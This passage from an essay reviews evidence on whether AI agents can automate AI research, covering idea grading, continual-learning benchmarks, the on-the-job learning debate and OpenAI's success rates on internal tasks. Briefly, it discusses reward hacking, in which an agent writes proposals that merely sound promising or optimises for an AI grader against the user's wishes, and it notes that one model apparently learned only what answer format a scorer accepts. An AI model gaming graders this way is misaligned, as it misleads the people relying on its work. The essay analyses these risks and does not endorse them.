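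The paper suggests using such forecasters to reward AI agents during training, so that they can learn from thousands of untried ideas. The obvious danger is reward hacking, since agents may get better at writing proposals that sound likely to work, which was already the weakness of the AI ideas in 2025. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains of a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Feeding in the results of real experiments from time to time should help, but it brings back much of the cost of running them.

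### Grading when experts disagree

Averaging several graders' scores reduces the effect of their disagreements. If their errors are independent, the average of four scores has half the random error of one. Si and colleagues collected 181 reviews, four or five for each project. When they counted every review separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. When they counted each project once, none of the differences was significant. Counting by project is better here because four bad reviews of one failed project are still evidence about only one idea. Past a certain point, adding projects is therefore more useful than adding reviewers.

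Graders also need human work for comparison, preferably without knowing which work is human. In METR's study of pull requests, for example, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human code that their projects had once accepted. Standards can also shift as people get used to AI. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their criteria because AI had met the old ones, or they may have learned that fluent writing can hide weak thinking. Mixing old and new human work into each round of grading would at least show whether the graders had become stricter in general.

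When a model gives the scores, as in METR's philosophy task, it shouldn't have to agree with experts more closely than they agree with one another. A fairer test compares each expert's scores with the average of the other experts' scores, then compares the model's scores with the same averages. A model that matches these averages as closely as a typical expert does has met the human standard, even if its agreement looks poor in absolute terms. But this test rewards agreement with the majority, which may be wrong about an unusual idea.

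AI judges are much cheaper than human ones, but they have their own biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A laboratory that let such a judge choose its projects would probably get competent work on familiar questions.

The best way to settle disagreement about which research questions to choose is to wait for results, as Si and colleagues did. Their projects were small enough for one person to finish in three months, but the model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was still about a year old when the study appeared. If a research direction took several years to prove itself, the model that chose it would be out of use before anyone could assess its judgement.

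## How is learning from experience tested, and do agents show it?

During SmolLM3's training, someone solved the noisy-loss problem quickly because they remembered a bug from an earlier project. Most of the benchmarks so far can't detect this ability, because the agent starts afresh on every task. Such a system is called stateless, while one that carries something over from earlier tasks is stateful. Researchers test continual learning by giving an agent a series of tasks, called a stream, and checking whether the early tasks help it with the later ones.

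### Three ways to carry experience forward

The simplest way to let an agent learn from experience is to leave everything in the model's context, the text it can process at once. An agent on its tenth bug can then reread its whole record of the first nine. Researchers call this in-context learning. The context has a size limit, so on long runs many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older parts of the record with a summary.

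An agent can also store notes or skills (reusable written instructions, such as how to run a project's tests) outside the context and look them up when it needs them. This avoids the context's size limit, but the agent can still forget. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out that old and new memories compete for limited space whenever the agent looks something up. A saved lesson can therefore still be useless to the agent.

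Finally, developers can train the model on its experience, which changes its weights, the numerical settings inside the network. Training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as an agent that adapts from accumulated experience, keeps its earlier abilities and applies what it learns to future tasks. The main benchmarks do not change the weights, so their results are a poor guide to what continued training could achieve.

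### Forgetting, transfer and gain

Suppose an agent works on three software projects in turn. Before it starts, and again after each project, testers try it on a separate set of bugs from all three and then erase whatever it learned from the test. These scores are invented:

| Stage | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After working on A | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
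| After working on B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| After working on C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Forward transfer is the effect of experience on tasks the agent hasn't reached yet. The score on B rises from 0.30 to 0.35 before the agent has worked on B, so the forward transfer to B is 0.05. For C it is 0.10. Backward transfer is the effect of later work on earlier tasks. Working on C raises the score on B by 0.05, but the score on A falls from 0.70 to 0.50 as the agent moves on to the other projects, a loss of 0.20 that is called forgetting.

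Filling in a table like this is expensive, because testers have to repeat every test after every stage. Gain is a cheaper measure. Testers run the same system through the same tasks with and without memory, and subtract one average score from the other. If an agent scores 0.62 with memory and 0.50 without, its gain is 0.12. To compare gains across different kinds of task, they divide by the room for improvement:

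normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

If the highest possible score is 0.90, the agent could have improved by 0.40, so its gain of 0.12 is 30% of the possible improvement.

Learning from experience can be tested by comparing an agent's scores on the same tasks with and without memory. This controls for task difficulty, whereas a score that rises over a sequence of tasks may rise only because the later tasks are easier. The comparison also separates learning from ability, since a strong model that scores 0.80 in both conditions has learned nothing useful from the earlier tasks.

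### An early attempt: LifelongAgentBench

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,396 short tasks in which an agent queries a database, types Linux commands or searches a network of linked facts. Each task requires skills from a fixed list, so the researchers can calculate how closely two tasks are related. If the shared skills make up half of one task's skills and all of the other's, the relatedness is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

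They then showed a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, the records of its most recent successes before each new task. These are its success rates:

| Earlier successes shown | Database | Linux commands | Linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% | ran out of memory |
| 64 | 78% | 44% | ran out of memory |

Experience greatly improved results on the database tasks. It helped modestly with Linux commands, but most of that gain disappeared when the model had 64 old records to read. The tasks require general skills, such as filtering a table, that a model can learn in ordinary training, so a stronger model could score well on all of them without learning anything from the stream.

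### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Continual Learning Bench* by giving each task a hidden structure that all its problems share. An agent can't know this structure in advance but can work it out from experience. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each of the six tasks, which contain 301 problems in total.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | What earns a high score |
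|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the important code is, how to run the tests | Fixing the bug in few steps |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Odd names and formats in the tables | Using few exploratory queries |
| Mapping radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | An accurate map of used frequencies |
| Predicting patients' survival | 20 | What affects survival across five differently coded studies | Beating the study's overall average |
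| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | A small forecasting error |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with far fewer queries. After question 20, the database gains a column with updated electronics prices but keeps the old one, so an agent that relies on its old notes will get wrong answers.

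Asawa and colleagues tested five models with several kinds of memory. Plain context keeps the whole record. With a notepad, the model writes and updates its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE maintains a "playbook" that it revises after every problem. The coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows. The table shows results for the two models they tested with several systems. Each score is the share of the possible improvement over GPT-5.4 without memory that was achieved.

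| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Normalised score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (one run) | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
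| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. That is a little better than it sounds, because some of the maximum scores are out of reach. A perfect score on the bug-fixing task requires fixing every bug in a single step, including the first, which the agent faces before it has seen the project. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, reports that work on human scores for some tasks is still under way, so nobody knows yet how much a person would gain.

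### Did plain context really beat memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of the notepad and ACE, and ACE also cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model. It is much less clear for Mem0, which matched plain context on gain in the paper and leads it 22.4% to 18.9% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. Mem0's actual scores are lower because it starts from a weaker memoryless baseline, which also gives it more room to improve.

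The average also hides large differences between tasks. Plain context had the highest score on only two of the six, radio signals and patient survival. Claude Code did best on the database and poker tasks, ACE on bug fixing, and the notepad on furniture sales.

Bug fixing is the closest of the six to research engineering. Mem0 had the largest gain on it, equivalent to about six steps per bug out of a budget of 40, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with its earlier experience than without it. But the researchers ran each memoryless baseline only once, and the published margins of error don't account for random variation in that run. GPT-5.4's total score without memory ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the system it ran in, and Mem0 had the lowest of these baselines. A difference of one or two points in gain is therefore weak evidence that one memory system is better than another.

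The failures are easier to interpret. In one run of the furniture task, an agent scored 0.945 and decided it had predicted too many sales in New York. It cut its forecast for one bed to about 228 a year for the next five years. The next score was 0.936, and the agent decided it had predicted too few. Its new forecast for the same bed rose by about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. A 0.009 change in a score covering 75 forecasts gave it little reason to change its forecast for one bed, but the agent gave the latest feedback more weight than everything it had learned before.

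In another run, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which it could estimate only from earlier studies. It had seen useful evidence in those studies, but it decided that the 28 groups didn't apply to the current study and gave them all the same estimate. An agent that learns bad lessons can also do worse than one with no memory. At poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) without memory and only 115 with its own notes.

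Plain context probably also benefits from streams short enough to fit in full. When the full record fits, a summary can only lose information. The record of a project lasting months wouldn't fit, so the agent would need some way of choosing what to keep.

### Can the tasks teach anything?

An agent can't learn much from a stream of unrelated tasks, so a low gain on such a stream results from the test's design. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds compositional streams, in which later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an agent might first write a program that reads a file format, then one that removes duplicate records, and later a tool that needs both. The paper contrasts these with naive streams, which are ordinary sequences of tasks that may share nothing reusable.

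The researchers tested memory systems on coding, online research and language reasoning. The systems were hard to tell apart on naive streams, but compositional streams showed much more clearly which ones helped the agent learn. Naive streams are still useful for finding memories that do harm, and the researchers found some. A laboratory needs to know both whether a memory system helps an agent learn and whether it does harm, because an engineer's next job may have little to do with the last one.

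Lessons can also do harm when the agent applies them to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on code repair. Giving the agent only the lessons learned from the same family of problems raised its average score from 0.713 to 0.816, with the same set of lessons available in both cases. In a larger test with 27 random task orders, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so using the shared memory was slightly worse, on average, than never updating the memory.

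### Is it worth writing skills down?

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can add to or revise a library of written skills. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, agents had a higher average score this way than when they solved every task independently.

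They then took away the skill library but let the agent keep its record and feedback. Across two models and three subjects, the average scores were:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every task independently | 0.469 |
| Record and feedback, no skill library | 0.585 |
| Record, feedback and skill library | 0.582 |

On average, then, writing down skills added nothing. It usually helped on tasks with one exact answer and usually hurt on open-ended ones, perhaps because the agent stuck too closely to what had worked before. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models in the study, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Many of its skills were too specific to reuse.

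Some of the improvement may also be shallow. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions that require an exact answer. The model probably didn't learn that much medicine from a few dozen tasks. It may mostly have learned what form of answer the scoring program would accept. That skill is useful in this benchmark, and engineers also have to learn a team's conventions, but it is a much smaller achievement than the jump in the score suggests.

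AgentMemoryBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, separates more of the effects that a single gain figure combines. It has modes for improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation to new tasks, and conflicts between old and new knowledge. It also requires agents to remember both how to do the work and what a particular user prefers, as someone joining a research team must, whereas other benchmarks usually test these separately.

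### Learning from one experiment to the next

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested learning across small machine-learning projects, such as forecasting electricity use or predicting an outcome from a table of data. Agents worked through streams of three to five related projects, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation throughout the stream, while another started every project from scratch.

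Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents led by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the end their average lead was 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience, while the other four agents finished within a point of their inexperienced copies.

Experience mostly gave agents a head start. Kimi K3, for instance, reached its first valid solution about nine minutes earlier with experience. After controlling for when the first solution came and how good it was, Qin and colleagues found no sign that experienced agents were better at improving on it. A 30-minute limit makes a head start look valuable, and in a test with one agent the advantage shrank as the limit rose to an hour. But if each experiment took a day of GPU time, skipping a few bad first attempts could save a great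 deal.

In another experiment, agents started every project afresh but received short cards summarising earlier findings from either related projects or an unrelated stream, while some agents got no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the related ones. The benefit may therefore have come from general advice about running experiments, which is also what helped DeepSeek V4 Pro most in Li and colleagues' tests. Very specific cards sometimes did harm, as when they led Sonnet to stick to a weaker type of model.

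### Are newer models better learners?

The models that Asawa and colleagues tested are now old, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only their original 12 systems in late November 2026. The best evidence about newer models comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* benchmark (EBR-bench), in which agents play an obscure wilderness board game ten times, taking notes as they go. They know that only the last two games count, and their score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that they complete in the better of those two. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with that of a control run in which the agent plays only two games, with no practice beforehand.

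In July 2026, these learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, and an outside audit found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch AI reports that more capable models now take better notes.

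GPT-6 Astra scored above the median person on average, and occasionally matched the best. A high score doesn't by itself show learning, and Astra's first results depended heavily on one powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned because it let players avoid much of the game's strategy. Astra's gain over the two-game control is much better evidence of learning.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures improvement within a single long task instead of across several. Agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and can submit their work for feedback as they go. One agent's progress on one task is erratic, but the average over all the tasks closely follows the curve

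S(t) = M / (1 + (m / t)^β)

where t is the working time, M is the score the agents are approaching, m is the time they need to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. With M = 60, m = 3 hours and β = 1, the average score is 30 after 3 hours and 48 after 12. Agents that kept their experience did better than agents that repeatedly started over, so the extra attempts alone can't explain the rise.

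ByteDance also found that the learning speed of leading models had doubled about every three months since September 2025. But a model's scores will also rise faster if it is just better at the work, so this is weaker evidence of better learning than a comparison with a copy of the same model without memory. Even so, this finding and the board-game results make it risky to judge today's agents by the scores of models from the spring.

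### What if the model already knows the answer?

A model trained on the answers will do well without memory and have little left to gain, so it can look like a poor learner. To prevent this, Epoch AI chose a game that few people write about, Asawa and colleagues disguised the names in their database, and Qin and colleagues hid the names of public datasets. Bug fixing is harder to disguise. The bugs in Continual Learning Bench come from two public projects, whose code may well have been in the models' training data. Low gains on that task could be partly due to this earlier exposure.

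### Does the order of the tasks matter?

Continual Learning Bench presents all nine bugs from one project before the ten from the other. This gives the agent a good chance to learn each project but never requires it to return to the first one. Alternating between the projects would be a harder test of memory and closer to the work of an engineer who handles several projects at once. The poker task brings back earlier opponents, so it can test whether the agent still remembers them.

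Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times, changing the order of problems within each part of a task where they could, so that one lucky order wouldn't decide the result. Guan and colleagues used a single order for each subject, from easy to hard, and a different order might have produced different gains. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. This resembles promotion at work, but agents that fail early never see the later tasks, so their learning is hard to compare with that of stronger agents.

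### How long would a realistic test be?

Even the longest of these streams are far shorter than a job. Qin and colleagues' five projects take two and a half hours in total. *MetaClaw* (2026) describes a benchmark of 44 simulated workdays, but each day in its main part has only 10 to 15 questions. *SCLATE* (2026) provides a simulated clock for testing agents over days or weeks. It treats the model, harness and memory as one system because models differ widely in how they use the same memory.

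A short stream of tasks can make useful learning look like a waste of time. Suppose an agent spends ten hours studying a codebase and saves one hour on every bug afterward. It is five hours behind after five bugs, but 90 hours ahead after 100. A longer stream also gives the agent more time to collect outdated notes and wrong conclusions, so multiplying the gain over an afternoon does not give the gain over a year. Epoch AI tried extending its board-game runs from 10 games to 18, but stopped because the extra practice cost a lot and made little difference.

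## Does taking over research work require learning on the job?

In a June essay, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that people are so useful because they learn on the job. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and he thinks this matters more than raw intelligence.

### The case for learning on the job

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools around language models, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips from them. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work, and unlike his human editors, they never got better at it. When he co-wrote an essay with a model and kept replacing its bad paragraphs with his own, it eventually began making good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

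Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one longer written instructions, a method by which nobody would learn to play. Session summaries have the same weakness. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December 2025, he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that AI companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's view of the problem, while the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution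 in 2026.

Steven Byrnes makes a more theoretical objection to relying on long contexts in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He argues that a model reading its context can only choose among explanations it can already represent, so more text won't help if the right explanation isn't one of them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the milder argument that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. These arguments seem to apply better to founding a new branch of science than to research engineering, because most of what an engineer learns on a project, such as which dataloader is slow, involves no new concepts.

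### The case for notes, long contexts and new models

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that users of coding agents rarely complain that the agent hasn't worked at the company for a year. A new employee may need six months to understand a codebase that a model can read. Amodei estimated a million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought broad training and long contexts might be enough for most purposes, though Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

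Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase acts as an external memory that most other jobs lack. He also pointed out that context lengths had hardly grown in two years, and that people find that models perform worse with very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem.

*When Memories Get Good* sides with Amodei and argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the field already treats continual learning largely as a matter of managing context.

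An engineer who reads and writes 30,000 tokens each working day would build up a record of roughly 3.75 million tokens in six months, nearly four times what fits in a million-token context. Good notes could easily shorten the record by that much, but only if whoever writes them can tell what will matter later.

New models can also make up for a lack of learning on the job. A weakness that a user could never correct may be gone in the next release. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel treats heavy advance training as a bad sign, since people can start a job without first practicing with every program they might use. A new model also lacks information about a private project unless somebody trains it on the project's records or gives it access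 to them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Patel's June essay that training could work much more like human learning than Patel allows. He argued that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he said both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt added that agents in 2025 were failing at three-hour software tasks for other reasons, so learning was not yet the main obstacle. That last point is weaker now because agents can finish some tasks that take people a week, which is long enough for learning to matter.

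Greenblatt also expects AI research to be fully automated before AI can learn from as few examples as the best people do. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* expects AI that codes better than people to speed up the research needed for flexible learning, and put the chance of such learning by the end of 2028 at 50%. If they are right, AI can take over research before it learns on the job as people do, and the automated research will lead to that kind of learning.

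### Newcomers and insiders

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and that most outside experts don't have. In this debate, the term therefore covers more than the text a model can see. For example, the maintainer of a program may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, find it quickly because the code is familiar, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. High-context workers have this knowledge, while low-context workers, such as new hires or freelancers, may be equally skilled but don't have it yet.

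The comparison used six jobs from five recent issues in one of METR's own repositories. The maintainers had handled all six as part of their normal work. Outside contractors then tried four of them, one in a slightly different version.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
| Changing the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
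| Half of the two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| Adding comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and their work on the statistical procedure still needed changes before it could be merged. Context also helped people judge the results. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes to review a submission and largely agreed with one another (correlations of 88–91%), while contractors took 8 minutes and agreed much less (50–60%).

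Three models from 2024 tried the same jobs, and the contractors' times predicted the models' success much better than the maintainers' times did. In about 30 attempts, no model managed to add the comments, a job that took a maintainer less than five minutes. But the models and the contractors had different problems. Some contractors didn't know the project's tools or had to refresh their memory of a statistical method. The models didn't have these gaps in knowledge, but they had trouble navigating the larger codebase. A newcomer's time may therefore be a good guide to how often an agent succeeds, even though the agent doesn't lack the same knowledge.

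### What could an eight-hour horizon mean for an insider?

As METR warns, an eight-hour horizon means less than eight hours of an experienced employee's work. How much less depends on whether newcomers take a constant multiple of the employee's time or a constant amount of extra time. In the table above, the ratios vary by a factor of three, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. The contractors may have needed about 80 minutes to get oriented, whatever the task.

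| Newcomer's time | Insider's time if newcomers take 18 times as long | If newcomers take 5 times as long | If newcomers need 80 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 27 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 hours | 38 hours 40 minutes |

Another small test by Kwa and colleagues supports the last column. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long its problems would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's contractors, who had no such experience, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. But on two problems estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours. Recordings of the contractors working on METR's own tasks also support it. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter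 and three quarters of the time.

Dividing eight hours by 18 is therefore probably far too pessimistic. But 80 minutes can't be the whole cost of being new, since hardly anyone learns in that time why a team abandoned an approach last spring. Bigger jobs tend to depend on more of this knowledge, and METR notes that new software engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. The insider's equivalent of an eight-hour job could be anything from about an hour and a half to nearly seven hours, depending on how much of the project's history it involves. (METR's own tasks need little context, so on those an insider would have less of an advantage.)

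Onboarding is also one reason Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone. New hires start to become useful after about a month, so an AI that can do month-long tasks might be able to acquire context as they do. This follows only if the tasks require the AI to acquire context, and a month-long task with everything important in its instructions would require little of that.

### Updating the weights during use

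CLaaS, a system that Fallah and colleagues introduced in June 2026, trains a model while people use it. After the agent handles a situation, a verifier scores the result and the system stores a record of what happened. A separate process trains on random samples of these records and loads the changes into the running model. It changes only a small set of added weights, not the original ones. The system can use each record for several updates, which is important because a real situation usually happens only once.

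The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had to follow several complicated rules while a second model sent it messages meant to make it break them. The second model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Before any learning, the attacks reduced Qwen3-8B's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. Qwen3-8B then worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

| Method | Success on groups not yet reached | Success on all groups at the end | Forgetting |
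|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not measured | 27.2% | not measured |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| Weight updates with PPO, a standard method | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Weight updates with self-distillation, which uses written feedback | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

Showing the model earlier examples did not help, but the best kind of training nearly tripled its success rate. The 61.2% figure is the most convincing because the model had not trained on those scenarios.

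This is good evidence that weight updates can teach something that examples in the context do not, at least to a small model. A leading model would probably make better use of the examples. Resisting manipulation is also more like a habit than like knowledge of a project, and training is good at changing habits. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier groups of the same task, so the model might have become worse at programming without their noticing. The system also needs a verifier, which much research lacks. With one training method, performance collapsed when old records were reused for too long.

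Lasting improvement is harder than a single successful update. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one.

### A project of six months

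Suppose a team spends six months on the manager's request to raise a model's score from 75% to 80%. By the end, an engineer who was there from the start knows things like these:

| What the engineer knows | Where an agent could find it |
|---|---|
| The new dataloader slows down on long runs | The bug report |
| Adding scientific papers made the model worse in month one | The experiment log, if someone recorded the failure |
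| A sudden drop in scores came from a fault in the test | An old chat message |
| The manager would accept 78% if the model stayed cheap to run | A conversation that nobody wrote down |
| A loss curve looks slightly wrong | Hundreds of earlier curves that the engineer has watched |

People could write down everything in the first four rows, and agents could in some ways do this more easily, since a harness can save every command and result automatically. For example, a code comment explaining the reason for Patel's lost optimisation might have prevented the loss.

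The loss curve is harder, because the engineer may not be able to explain what looks wrong. An agent could still keep all the old curves and compare them with the new one, or learn during training from the curves of many other projects. But it would have to decide to make the comparison, which an experienced engineer does without trying. The saxophone analogy is less convincing here. A beginner can't learn to play from written notes, but a model that can already train other models is more like an experienced player, who can get a lot out of notes on an unfamiliar piece.

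Both sides can accept that an agent might do better than a new employee in the first week, when it can read in minutes what takes a person days. They disagree about how the two would compare by month six. If notes are a good substitute for learning on the job, an agent with a complete record should keep pace with the employee, and any gap should depend on the record's quality. If Patel is right, the gap should widen, because each new summary loses more of the reasons behind old decisions while the employee's judgement keeps improving. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and Li and colleagues found that lessons from one task could mislead an agent on the next, but neither test lasted long enough to show whether such a gap grows.

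### An experiment that would separate the two positions

*Continual Learning Exam* locates an agent's learning in its weights and in its stored notes and records. A laboratory could run copies of the same agent on one real project for six months and vary each of these separately.

| Version of the agent | Notes and records | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Erased after each task | Fixed |
| With notes | Kept | Fixed |
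| Trained | Erased after each task | Updated every week |
| With notes and training | Kept | Updated every week |
| With notes and upgrades | Kept | Replaced whenever a better general model comes out |

After one, three and six months, every version would get the same new jobs, such as finding a planted fault or choosing which two of ten experiments to fund. Engineers from the project would also do these jobs, as would equally skilled newcomers given a week to read the project's full written record. Experts would grade the work without knowing who or what had done it. The newcomers are essential because if they do much worse than the project's engineers, the record is probably missing something important.

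If notes can replace weight updates, the version with only notes should stay as close to the insiders throughout as the version with notes and training. If they can't, the version with training should gain a growing advantage. A tie would be harder to interpret than a win for training, since the laboratory might have used a poor training method.

Cost is the main difficulty, because the laboratory would have to run five versions of the agent for six months and pay engineers and newcomers to do the same test jobs. A cheaper version could use the private records of a finished project. Agents would see the records up to a certain date and choose the next experiment, and researchers would compare that choice with what the team later learned. But the team ran only the experiments it chose, so researchers couldn't tell from the records whether an agent that chose a different one was right.

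## How often do agents succeed at the real tasks of AI laboratories?

AI companies have records of agents working on real projects, because their researchers use agents every day. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published success rates based on such records. Researchers gave the agents these tasks because they wanted the work done, not because the tasks were easy to score.

### How OpenAI scored the work

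Real tasks rarely come with a verifier, so for the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether the coding agents had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long they would take a human. Both the success judgments and these times are estimates.

OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, and every point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out the uncertain tasks probably matters more, because records usually show whether an agent repaired a broken program but may not show for months whether it chose a good experiment. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome, and the agents succeed at 46% of those 60. Their success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40.

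The two reports also treat human help differently. In September, OpenAI counted successes in which a researcher had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The main November figures include only tasks that agents completed without help. This is closer to METR's method, which also gives agents no help, but it may slightly understate what agents can do, because a researcher who corrects an agent after ten minutes may only be saving time on a task the agent would have finished anyway.

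Mistakes by the classifier could make the rates too high. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. An AI classifier can easily miss such errors, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index did.

### Success by length and kind of work

OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

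The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with figures from TechRadar and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
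| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

(Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, so they may overlap with the narrower ones.)

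The high rate for technical questions fits what OpenAI's staff have noticed. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them.

An agent's monitoring of training runs is harder to judge from a success rate. Most of the time a run is fine, and an agent that reports this correctly has done its job. But missing one fault like the one in SmolLM3's random numbers could do more harm than dozens of correct reports did good.

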